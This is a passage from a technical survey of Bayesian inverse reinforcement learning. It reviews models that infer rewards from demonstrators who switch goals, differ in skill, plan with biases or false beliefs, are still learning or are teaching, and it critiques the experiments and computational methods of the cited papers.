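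More recent work applies the same basic idea to a wider range of problems. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses neural networks to represent an unknown number of reward functions. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, report that a Dirichlet process sampler perfectly separated two types of demonstrator on a 10 × 10 grid. It scored 1.000 on the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between two groupings, while a maximum-entropy model with one reward scored 0.000. This comparison is uninformative, because a model with one reward puts every trajectory in the same group and so must score 0.

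### Splitting a trajectory into subgoals

The models above give each trajectory a single reward, but a demonstrator may pursue several goals in turn. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How apply the same prior on groupings to individual actions. Each group has a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward, and all other states have no reward. The demonstrator chooses each action using a softmax policy towards its group's subgoal. Several very simple rewards can then produce a complicated trajectory.

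The candidate subgoals are only the states that the demonstrator visited, so the program can compute the optimal Q-values for all of them once, at the start, and needs no forward planning while it samples. This restriction assumes that the demonstrator eventually reaches each of its goals. If a forager keeps failing to find the food it wants, the model has to assign it some other goal.

Michini and How ran three tests on a grid of 400 squares with walls, with simulated demonstrators who always acted optimally:

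- When the demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn, the sampler found all three locations within 100 iterations, though it was still unsure which subgoal some of the actions served.
- When the demonstrator maximised a single reward made from six features, the model predicted its actions about as well as three standard methods, although its own assumptions were false.
- When the demonstrator visited four subgoals and ended where it began, the model found all four, while the standard methods never settled on a good solution because each of them fits a single fixed reward.

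On the single-reward problem, the new method took 15.3 seconds to set up and 0.21 seconds per iteration, or roughly 20 seconds in total for 20 iterations. The 2007 Bayesian method took 3.27 seconds per iteration and needed about 100 iterations, which comes to more than five minutes. Michini and How warn that their code was not optimised.

The printed formula for updating a subgoal appears to contain an error. It adds the probabilities of the actions in the group, but the model requires multiplying them. If a subgoal makes nine actions highly probable and a tenth almost impossible, the tenth barely affects the sum but brings the product close to zero. It is unclear whether the code used the sum.

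Allowing several goals gives the observer another way to explain apparent mistakes. The forager's three right turns could be errors by an animal that always wants the left path, or correct choices on visits when it wanted the right path. We can compare these explanations using a concentration of 1 and two equally probable subgoals.

| Assumed η | One goal (left), three errors | Two goals, each action serving the goal it fits | Favoured explanation |
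|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | One goal, by 25 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Two goals, by about 6,500 to 1 |

The figures are prior times likelihood for each explanation. An observer will infer one goal pursued badly if they believe the forager is careless, and two goals pursued well if they believe it is skilled. Michini and How leave η for the user to set, so the user's guess about skill largely determines how many goals the model infers.

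### Animals whose goals change over time

The subgoal model ignores the order of actions, so it cannot learn that a thirsty mouse tends to stay thirsty until it drinks. Neuroscientists have developed models that track such changes, and several have tested them on the same data from Rosenberg and colleagues, who recorded mice moving freely in the dark through a labyrinth of 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at one end point. Another ten were not short of water and had none in the maze.

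In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled the reward as a changing mixture of fixed maps:

ρₜ(s) = the sum over maps k of wₖ(t) × uₖ(s)

Each map uₖ assigns a reward to every location, and the weight wₖ(t) is how much that map contributes at time t. The prior on the weights is a random walk, in which each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change, so goals shift gradually. The mouse follows the maximum causal entropy policy for its current reward, as if that reward would never change.

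For the thirsty mice, the best-fitting model had one map centred on the water and another centred on the maze entrance, or home. The water map dominated at first, and home became the most rewarding place after about six seconds. For the other mice, the model had a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the maze but made home unattractive. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two maximum-entropy models with fixed rewards.

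Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more than a hundred trajectories. They also had to select trajectories that followed a similar course, since all of them share one set of weights over time. Like other maximum-entropy models, this one has no separate η for skill, so the weights shrink both when a tired mouse starts choosing carelessly and when it still chooses carefully but cares less about its goals.

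Other models have the animal switch between goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the next goal depends only on the current one. It found a "thirsty" goal and a "tired" goal in the water-restricted mice, and an "exploring" goal and a "tired" goal in the others. The water-restricted mice typically headed for the water and then gradually returned to the entrance.

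*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of memory. The chance of switching goals depends on the animal's location as well as its current goal. A mouse near the water port has probably just drunk and is likely to turn to something else, while a mouse far from it may be getting thirsty again. The reward within each goal can also depend on the last few locations, so a mouse can prefer places it has not just visited. The models with memory outperformed those without it on two animal datasets. However, the computation grows quickly, since remembering two locations in the 127-point labyrinth means planning over 127², or 16,129, combinations.

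Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this by using a small neural network, with about 50,000 parameters, to summarise the whole history and estimate the probability of each goal at every step. To test it, they simulated 1,024 trajectories in which a demonstrator on a 5 × 5 grid sets out for a goal but may give up and turn back. Its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points each time it hits a barrier, to a maximum of 90%. In the one trajectory they show in detail, the network's estimate of the current goal tracks this rising chance and switches sharply after repeated hits. The older switching model predicted actions almost as well but was worse at recovering the demonstrator's reward function after it gave up.

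Sheng and colleagues found three goals in the thirsty mice's behaviour and identify them as water, home and exploration. Their model's log-likelihood on held-out behaviour was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues. If these are per-step averages in natural logarithms, the models gave the mouse's actual choice typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. The comparison may unfairly favour the newer model, because in these experiments its network takes both the current location and the current action as input. If the test score uses the resulting goal probabilities, the network's input already includes the choice it is supposed to predict.

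All these models assume that the animal pursues its current goal with softmax noise. Most estimate a single best-fitting set of rewards, so they give little indication of how many other combinations of goals and errors would fit almost as well. They also work best with a limited number of locations. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) applies a related model to free movement, but recovers rewards only in the experiments with discrete locations, because the calculation requires a sum over actions that is otherwise intractable.

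### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Demonstrators may share a goal but differ in how well they pursue it. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) gives each demonstrator an expertise level between 0 and 1 in every state, so a demonstrator can be expert in one part of a task and poor in another. At 1 the demonstrator follows the best policy, and near 0 it acts almost at random. The method infers these levels along with a single good policy, but it does not infer a reward or model how actions affect later states.

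Beliaev and Pedarsani extended this approach to rewards. In their model, demonstrator i has its own inverse temperature ηᵢ and acts on the true reward plus a personal bias εᵢ. A forager with a low ηᵢ chooses erratically, while one with a large bias reliably chooses the wrong path. Each demonstrator influences the estimate of the true reward in proportion to its ηᵢ, so a nearly random forager has little influence.

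The likelihood alone would let the model set the shared true reward to zero and explain everybody's behaviour by personal bias, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases. A penalty on the squared bias is equivalent to a Gaussian prior that centres each demonstrator's reward on the shared one, which gives the model the same structure as the hierarchical models above. Those models treat a forager's departure from the group as a difference in taste, while this one treats it as an error. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour, so the observer has to know in advance whether the demonstrators were all trying to do the same thing.

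Beliaev and Pedarsani tested their method in a simulated grid world, where each data set had 40 trajectories from each of five demonstrators. They varied the demonstrators' noise and bias across 121 settings, with 100 random seeds for each. Their method scored 30.3% higher on average than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It helped most when demonstrators were strongly biased but chose precisely, a case that estimating η alone cannot handle.

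They also tested it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, using three demonstrators per data set. The table covers the case where the learner could not practise in the simulator, and gives each learned policy's score as a multiple of the best demonstrator's score in the same row.

| Demonstrators | Expertise only | No model of skill | Skill and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
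| Noisy, unbiased | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Precise but biased | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Precise and unbiased | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The "expertise only" column shows the 2022 method, which assumes that every demonstrator knows the true reward and does badly whenever that is false. When the demonstrators are good, modelling their skill does not improve the results. The method also struggled on the harder task of making a simulated one-legged robot hop. Given one trajectory each from an expert, a half-trained policy and a barely trained policy, it did better than the version without a model of skill but worse than when it learned from the expert alone.

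The experimenters generated each demonstrator's biases independently and at random in the grid world and Lunar Lander tests, so the biases tended to cancel out across the group. But if all five foragers misremember the fork in the same way, the model will include that bias in its estimate of the true reward.

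## Models of agents that plan badly in systematic ways

A softmax model takes a repeated mistake for a preference. The observer can avoid this by writing a program that makes the same mistake. The program takes a reward function and a description of the demonstrator's weakness, such as how impatient it is or what it wrongly believes, and returns a policy. The observer puts a prior on both the reward and the weakness and infers them from the record. In the three-stage model, P(π | ρ) then puts its probability on the policies that a demonstrator with such a weakness would follow. A researcher has to think of the weakness first, although some methods try to learn the whole planner from data.

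Most work does not model agents as planning badly in systematic ways. Rawat and Rust describe both economics and machine learning as inferring preferences by assuming that people are rational.

### Temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model false beliefs and a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values an outcome d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. An ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because the ratio between the discounted values of the two sums stays the same however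 far off they are.

Some people foresee their own reversals and others don't. Evans and colleagues call them sophisticated and naive, and represent both with one pair of equations:

C(a | s, d) ∝ exp(η × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = ρ(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average, over next states s′ and next actions a′, of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

C is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and EU is the expected utility of that action when it lies d steps in the future. Each equation refers to the other because the value of an action depends on what the demonstrator expects to do next. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. The naive demonstrator draws it from C(a′ | s′, d + 1), assuming it will weigh its options then as it does now. The sophisticated demonstrator draws it from C(a′ | s′, 0), because it recognises that the next step will be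 the present when it acts. Both actually choose with d = 0, so only the sophisticated demonstrator predicts its own choices correctly.

In their main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The town has a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop, and the short route to the cafe passes the farther branch. Suppose that k = 1, that donuts give a reward of 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and that the cafe gives 4 on arrival and 8 one step later. The total reward is then 12 for the cafe and only 2 for donuts.

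| Option | Steps away | Value from the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2 | 1.33 |
| Farther donut shop | 3 | 0.90 |
| Cafe by the short route | 5 | 1.81 |
| Cafe by a longer route that avoids donuts | 7 | 1.39 |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the cafe by the short route. When she reaches the door of the farther donut shop, donuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 to her and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.33, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end in donuts, which are worth 0.90 to her when she sets out, and takes the longer route.

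Alice's walk is hard to explain without temptation. If she had simply wanted donuts, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had simply wanted the cafe, she would have walked on. With temptation in the model, if we scale the cafe's rewards and keep everything else fixed, their total must lie between about 8.8 and 21.6. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it she would have resisted the donuts. Evans and colleagues also find in their posterior that the cafe must be better than the donuts, but not too much better.

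### Inferring tastes, beliefs and impatience together

A person may also head for a restaurant without knowing that it has closed. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues give the demonstrator a probability distribution p over possible states of the world, which it updates by Bayes' theorem as it sees more. It chooses actions by averaging their expected utility over the states it thinks possible. The full posterior is

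P(ρ, p, type, k, η | actions) ∝ P(actions | ρ, p, type, k, η) × P(ρ, p, type, k, η)

where the type says whether the demonstrator discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. The priors are independent and uniform over bounded ranges. Evans and colleagues divide the continuous quantities into a grid and compute the posterior exactly by enumeration. This is practical only because the town is tiny.

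The added unknowns interact. Suppose the town also has a noodle shop, now closed, on Beth's longer route. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and found the shop shut. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed. The observer could distinguish these explanations by watching her on a day when she has already seen the closed sign.

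Evans and colleagues then give the model three lunches by one person, who eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once, by Beth's longer route. The model gives a probability of 0.59, with a 95% interval of ±0.05, that the person prefers the cafe, although counting choices would suggest a preference for donuts. Someone who prefers the cafe could easily give in to temptation twice, but someone who prefers donuts has little reason to take the longer route. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and can explain the detour only as noise. The lower the prior probability of high noise, the further the probability that the person prefers the cafe rises above 0.59.

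That figure is odds of only 1.4 to 1, so the model gives little weight to the count. The figure also depends on the uniform priors, which make strong temptation as plausible as weak temptation before the observer has seen anything.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people draw the same conclusions.

In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk. Because the earlier episodes had already indicated which restaurant the person liked, this tests whether people recognise temptation, not whether they can infer tastes in spite of it.

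In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words. They saw no earlier episodes and weren't told whether the walker knew which shops were open. The experimenters sorted the answers into categories and compared them with how well each kind of explanation accounted for the walk under the model. The participants and the model agreed on the three best explanations. Both ranked false beliefs (such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop) and plain tastes (such as liking the farther shop better) above temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains Alice's walk only for a narrow range of tastes, so most of its prior probability goes to walks she didn't take.

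In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% said that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±7 points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error. The 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 68%, so the judges may have been evenly split. The 54% is also not directly comparable to the model's 59%, which is one observer's confidence rather than a share of observers. If every judge had held the model's belief and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have said the cafe, but 23 said donuts.

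None of these experiments had a right answer, because Alice and Beth are fictional. The results show that people often explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, and that a Bayesian model can do the same. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### Planning with ready-made routines

People also simplify planning by considering only some of their options. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking, a taxi and the bus without considering borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if it would be fastest. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an observer who ignores this could conclude from a taxi ride that the person enjoys sitting in taxis.

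They model such routines as options. An option consists of a policy, a set of states where the demonstrator can start it, and a rule for when it ends. A single action counts as an option that ends after one step. The demonstrator makes a softmax choice among its options, based on values that take its own later noise into account. The observer sees only the actions, so it must add up every sequence of options that could have produced them:

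P(D | ρ) = the sum over option sequences i of P(D | sequence i) × P(sequence i | ρ)

An observer must also infer which routines the demonstrator has and which of them it was following at each moment. The observer can detect routines when the demonstrator passes through the same places on the way to different destinations. For example, a taxi driver who knows the way to work may drive there first whenever a passenger wants to go nearby. Under a standard model, the observer would have to attribute this detour to a liking for the roads along it.

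Cundy and Filan simulated this driver on a grid of 25 cells, up to five of which carried no penalty for entering. The observer had to work out which. When the models were given the driver's routines, the hierarchical model kept giving the true reward a high probability as more trips were added, while the standard Bayesian model's probability for it fell toward zero. In a harder test, the observer knew only that the driver had up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells. After five trips, the hierarchical model gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, and the standard model gave it less than 0.03. However, the simulated driver did plan with routines, as the hierarchical model assumes, and both models had the right value of η.

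Cundy and Filan also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer sees a player's first few clicks and must pick the target from two articles, the real one and a random one equally far away. The correct answer is known because the game gives each player the target. They assumed that players know how to reach a number of popular pages, such as "United States" and "Europe". The best fit to the records had about 150 such pages and an η of 0.4 for choosing among routines, compared with 3.0 for the clicks within a routine.

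Adding routines raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about as good as an existing method based on topic similarity, but worse than the best method with hand-designed features. Cundy and Filan left out every game in which a player used the back button, because it would have complicated the state. This probably removed many of the games in which players noticed a mistake, which are the most interesting for a model of bad planning.

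The number of option sequences that fit a record of behaviour can grow exponentially. Cundy and Filan could infer the options themselves only on the small grid, and they say their method would not scale to the 150 options needed for Wikispeedia.

### Planning with limited effort

A demonstrator may have the right goal, accurate beliefs and no temptations, and still fail because it did not plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a maze in which each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key on the first of two doors and can then never reach the gem. A softmax model treats this as a random slip, whereas a model of limited planning explains that the agent looked only far enough ahead to see that the first door would bring it closer.

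"Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents" models an agent that searches for a plan until it has examined a limited number of states, then carries out the partial plan it has found. The limit is drawn at random for each search and averages 38 states with the default settings. The search is noisy, but tends to examine states that are easy to reach and seem close to the goal. The agent plans again only when its plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer must therefore also infer the agent's current plan and how hard it searched for it. Backtracking and dead ends are the best evidence about both, because they show where the agent stopped looking ahead.

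The observer can't sum over every possible plan, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of weighted hypotheses and updates them as new data arrive. In their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), each hypothesis, or particle, consists of a goal and a plan.

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, with no plan yet.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan covers this step. If it doesn't, draw a search budget and extend the plan.
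3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given what its plan predicted.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones. The program can then also propose new goals close to the agent's present position, or new plans from the point where the old ones went wrong.
5. Estimate the probability of a goal as its share of the total weight.

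Most steps need no new planning, because the particles' plans already cover them. A softmax model has to compute values for every goal before it can interpret the first action.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two softmax observers on four tasks: driving a taxi, collecting gems, stacking lettered blocks into words, and attacking computer servers. The ordinary softmax observer sampled states at random when computing values, while the assisted one was given the states the agent would visit. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after a quarter and after three quarters of the trajectory.

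| Task | Possible goals | SIPS, early and late | Assisted softmax, early and late | Seconds per step, SIPS and ordinary softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.42, 0.86 | 2.55, 0.16 |
| Gems | 3 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.80 | 0.86, 154 |
| Words | 5 | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.96 | 4.15, 63.6 |
| Servers | 20 | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.94, 1.00 | 28.0, 1,069 |

The ordinary softmax observer did no better than chance on the gems and servers tasks, because its values never converged. The assisted softmax observer was more accurate than SIPS late in every task, and early in one of them. The main advantages of SIPS are therefore that it can handle large problems computationally and often recognises the goal early. The data also favoured SIPS, since its own agent model, with matching settings, generated the imperfect trajectories.

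SIPS also did fairly well on other data, which consisted of 30 trajectories from each of five people. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, it ranked the person's true goal first in 79% of cases for the gems and 73% for the words.

Eight people also watched ten gem trajectories, six of them flawed, and judged the agent's goal as they watched. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the assisted softmax observer. In one trajectory, the agent turned back for a key needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS switched to the blue gem, but the softmax observer continued to favour the yellow one. Its default settings may partly explain this. With a goal worth 1, γ = 0.9 and η = 1, a step away from the goal is worth at most 0.19 less than a step towards it, so a softmax agent is at most 1.2 times as likely to step towards its goal as away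 from it. Under this assumption, a change of direction provides very little evidence about the goal. A higher η might have brought the softmax observer's judgements closer to people's.

SIPS as described needs a short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the list for the word task, where the target could be any of 145 to 807 English words. Its program guesses words that would complete the stacks it sees, then discards guesses that make the builder's actions irrational. For example, "pink" is a plausible guess when someone puts an I on top of N and K, but not after they put a T on top of the P. On a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical guesses, the program scored up to 0.36 against the guesses of 100 people, compared with 0.31 for exact Bayesian inference over all the words. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against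 each other. People held on to misleading early guesses more than the program did when it kept many hypotheses. The program resembled people most when it kept only two.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

Evans and colleagues model a demonstrator that may be wrong about the state of the world, such as whether a shop is open. A demonstrator can also be wrong about what its actions do, like the forager that wants the food on the right but misremembers where the paths lead.

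Suppose the observer gives a 10% chance that the forager remembers the two paths swapped. A forager that wants the right-hand food and has them swapped behaves exactly like one that wants the left-hand food and remembers correctly. More visits for food can't separate the two cases, so if the first is true, the probability of the true reward levels off at 0.10. A task in which the observer already knows the reward can help separate them. Suppose that on dry days the forager is known to want water, which is on the left, and it goes right on seven of ten visits. A swapped memory is then about six times as probable as a correct one, so the visits for food now suggest that the forager wants the right-hand food. The table assumes η = 1.

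| What the observer allows for | What it sees | Probability that the forager wants the right-hand food |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory only | 10 visits for food | 0.02 |
| 10% chance of swapped memory | 10 visits for food | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of swapped memory | 100 visits for food | 0.10 |
| 10% chance of swapped memory | 10 visits for food and 10 for water | 0.85 |

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a person follows a maximum causal entropy policy but computes it with a possibly mistaken internal model of what actions do. They first fit the internal model to the person's actions on tasks with known rewards, then keep it fixed while inferring rewards on new tasks. One training task isn't enough, because the observer could then explain any behaviour by supposing that the person believes every action leads to the target. Using several tasks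 with different targets rules this out. A prior that keeps the internal model close to the real world also helps, if the person's beliefs are in fact close to it.

In a simulated grid world, the two-stage method accurately learned the reward of a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs, while a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. Estimating the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their rationality.

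They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the game ran more slowly in the fitted internal model than in reality. A program then worked out what each player expected an action to do and chose the real action whose effect would come closest to that. With the program's help, players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. On a scale of 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the program also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is probably easier for anyone to fly. The study only compared playing with and without the program, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from getting the players' beliefs right. It also didn't infer the players' rewards.

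When no task has a known reward, the observer must infer beliefs and rewards together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) gave an early method, but Reddy and colleagues note that its experiments assumed the demonstrator's beliefs to be correct. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) trains optimal agents for a range of possible beliefs in advance, then finds the one that best explains the behaviour. It reports that this recovers the beliefs and rewards of a simulated agent.

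Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty. A demonstrator may head for a place because it is very rewarding or because the demonstrator is too optimistic about getting there. They control this with a prior on how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. The observer maximises

log probability of the actions + λ × log probability that the demonstrator's model gives to what really happened next

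A large λ expresses confidence that the demonstrator understands its world. On a 5 × 5 grid with a single goal in one corner, Wei and colleagues converted the inferred rewards into probabilities of being the goal. With λ = 0.001, the true corner got a probability of only 0.21, and the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves towards it. With λ = 0.5, the corner got 0.43 and there were fewer such moves. The demonstrator had no false beliefs, so a stronger prior on accuracy was bound to help. Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work.

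Theory is more encouraging when the reward is known. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem for the case where an observer knows an agent's reward and can alter its environment in many ways, including by hiding things from the agent. If the agent responds almost optimally to every change, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that affect its reward. However, this condition excludes agents with seriously false beliefs about those parts, because they would respond badly to some of the changes.

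### Demonstrators who are still learning

All the models so far assume that the demonstrator already knows what it wants. But someone who has just joined a film service may watch many genres before finding out that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the demonstrator is still learning. The demonstrator's changing estimate of the reward is now unknown too, and the order of its choices is evidence about that estimate, whereas the order carried no information in the earlier forager example.

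The analysis covers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's total shortfall from the best fixed policy grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so its average shortfall shrinks towards zero. A softmax learner applies softmax to its current estimates, which converge to the truth. The observer might want to infer the best action, the softmax policy for the true reward, or the reward values themselves. A guarantee means that the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero.

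| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The softmax policy for the true reward | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward values | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The impossibility proof uses a forager that always goes left, which has no regret whether the rewards for left and right are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). Whatever rewards the observer guesses, it will be wrong by at least 0.25 on every visit in one of the two cases. To predict the best action, the observer can name the learner's latest choice. If there is one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's.

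Softmax learners reveal more because they keep making mistakes, and the more reward a mistake loses, the less often they make it. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and takes logarithms of the counts to get relative rewards. Suppose a forager with the reward (1, 0) and η = 1 chooses at random for 100 visits while it learns, and then goes left 73% of the time. The observer estimates that left is better by 0.47 after 200 visits and by 0.89 after 1,000. The estimate approaches the true value of 1 as the early visits matter less. The observer has to know η and must wait until the learner has tried every action.

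Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the other two questions about softmax learners as conjectures. With one state, their result on reward values implies weaker versions of these conjectures, with less sharp rates, because an observer whose estimates are all within e of the truth loses at most 2e by choosing the action that looks best.

### Demonstrators who are teaching

Someone who wants to teach may act inefficiently on purpose. A cook preparing chicken for a beginner might wash their hands with exaggerated care to show that raw meat is dangerous. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who knows how an observer would interpret each trajectory:

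P_show(trajectory | ρ) ∝ P_observe(ρ | trajectory)^α

P_observe is the posterior of a Bayesian observer who thinks the demonstrator is just doing the task, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations. Suppose an outer and an inner route both lead to goal X. People who want X take each route half the time, while people who want goal Y end up at X by the inner route 10% of the time and by the outer route 2% of the time. An observer who initially considers the two goals equally likely gives X a probability of 0.96 after seeing the outer route and 0.83 after seeing the inner one. A teacher with α = 10 therefore takes the outer route about four times as often as the inner one.

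To interpret a demonstration correctly, the observer also has to infer whether the demonstrator is teaching. Loops and detours that make one goal stand out are evidence of teaching, and so is the presence of an audience. Ho and colleagues tested the model with 60 people who moved around a grid, either to reach a known goal or to show a partner where it was. In three trials with each goal, people showing a partner took the route that better revealed the goal 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for the others.

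In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of safe tiles and retraced their steps 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were just crossing. Ho and colleagues then ran a standard algorithm that does not account for teaching on the trajectories, and it learned the true rewards better from showing than from doing.

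That result is less reassuring than it seems, because the experimenters let the algorithm give a positive reward only to the goal tile. When a teacher circled on a safe tile, the algorithm could give that tile a reward of at most zero. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that the teacher liked being there.

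## How the posterior is computed

The slow part of computing a softmax posterior is forward planning, which a sampler has to repeat for almost every reward it tries. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bajgar, Abate and colleagues timed the 2007 sampler, PolicyWalk, on a grid of 144 squares and found that it needed about four minutes to produce the equivalent of one independent sample of the reward.

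Problems with very many states need a neural network to approximate the Q-values. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training one such network can take hours, and a sampler would have to do it thousands of times.

### Shortcuts that the problem allows

If the demonstrator's policy never changes, its actions are independent given the policy, so the program can reduce the record to a count of how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. After planning once for a candidate reward, the program can score a million steps almost as fast as a hundred. Counts are not enough for demonstrators who are still learning or following an earlier plan, which is why SIPS has to store a plan with each hypothesis.

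Conjugate priors remove some of the sampling, because the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior and the program only has to update a few numbers. For the action probabilities in one state, the conjugate prior is a Dirichlet distribution, and the update adds the number of times the demonstrator took each action to that action's parameter. The forager's Beta(8, 4) came from this rule. But the counts are separate for each state, so the demonstrator's choices in one state don't affect the estimates for similar states. Softmax policies don't have a conjugate prior of this kind.

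Another shortcut is to consider only a finite list of rewards, plan once for each, and keep the results. Karlsson (2014), in *Learning to Play Games from Multiple Imperfect Teachers*, combined this shortcut with Dirichlet priors to extend the policy-optimality model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf to noughts and crosses. The board has 3⁹ = 19,683 configurations, many of them illegal. Karlsson's program stores counts only for the boards a teacher met, and draws the policy's behaviour on any other board when a calculation first reaches it. It also measures a policy's loss only on the recorded boards. Random behaviour on boards the teacher never saw therefore matters less, though it still affects the values of the boards that lead to them.

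The list of candidate rewards limits how good the answer can be. On random problems with 20 states, Karlsson found that raising the number of candidates from 20 to 60 lowered the loss, and that 120 made no further difference. For noughts and crosses, the program used 60 candidate rewards built from 13 features, such as the number of lines with two matching symbols. The three simulated teachers each ignored some of these features, and none valued completing a line. A policy planned for the average of their three inferred rewards scored better than policies planned for each reward separately. The opponent was weak, since it played at random unless it could win at once. Karlsson used no records of human play.

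If an observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of 13 features, it has only 13 numbers to infer, however many states there are. But a weighted sum can't represent interactions between features, such as a place being good only if it has both food and cover. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses a Gaussian process as the prior, which can represent such rewards. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Here the inputs are a state's features and the output is its reward. The method also learns which features matter.

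Levine and colleagues tested their method on grids of 1,024 squares, where the true reward was positive near objects of both of two particular colours and negative near the first colour alone. With 16 or more example paths, their method learned rewards whose optimal policies did as well as the optimal policy for the true reward, while methods that assume the reward is a weighted sum of features did not. The simulated demonstrators followed the maximum-entropy policy that Levine and colleagues' method assumes.

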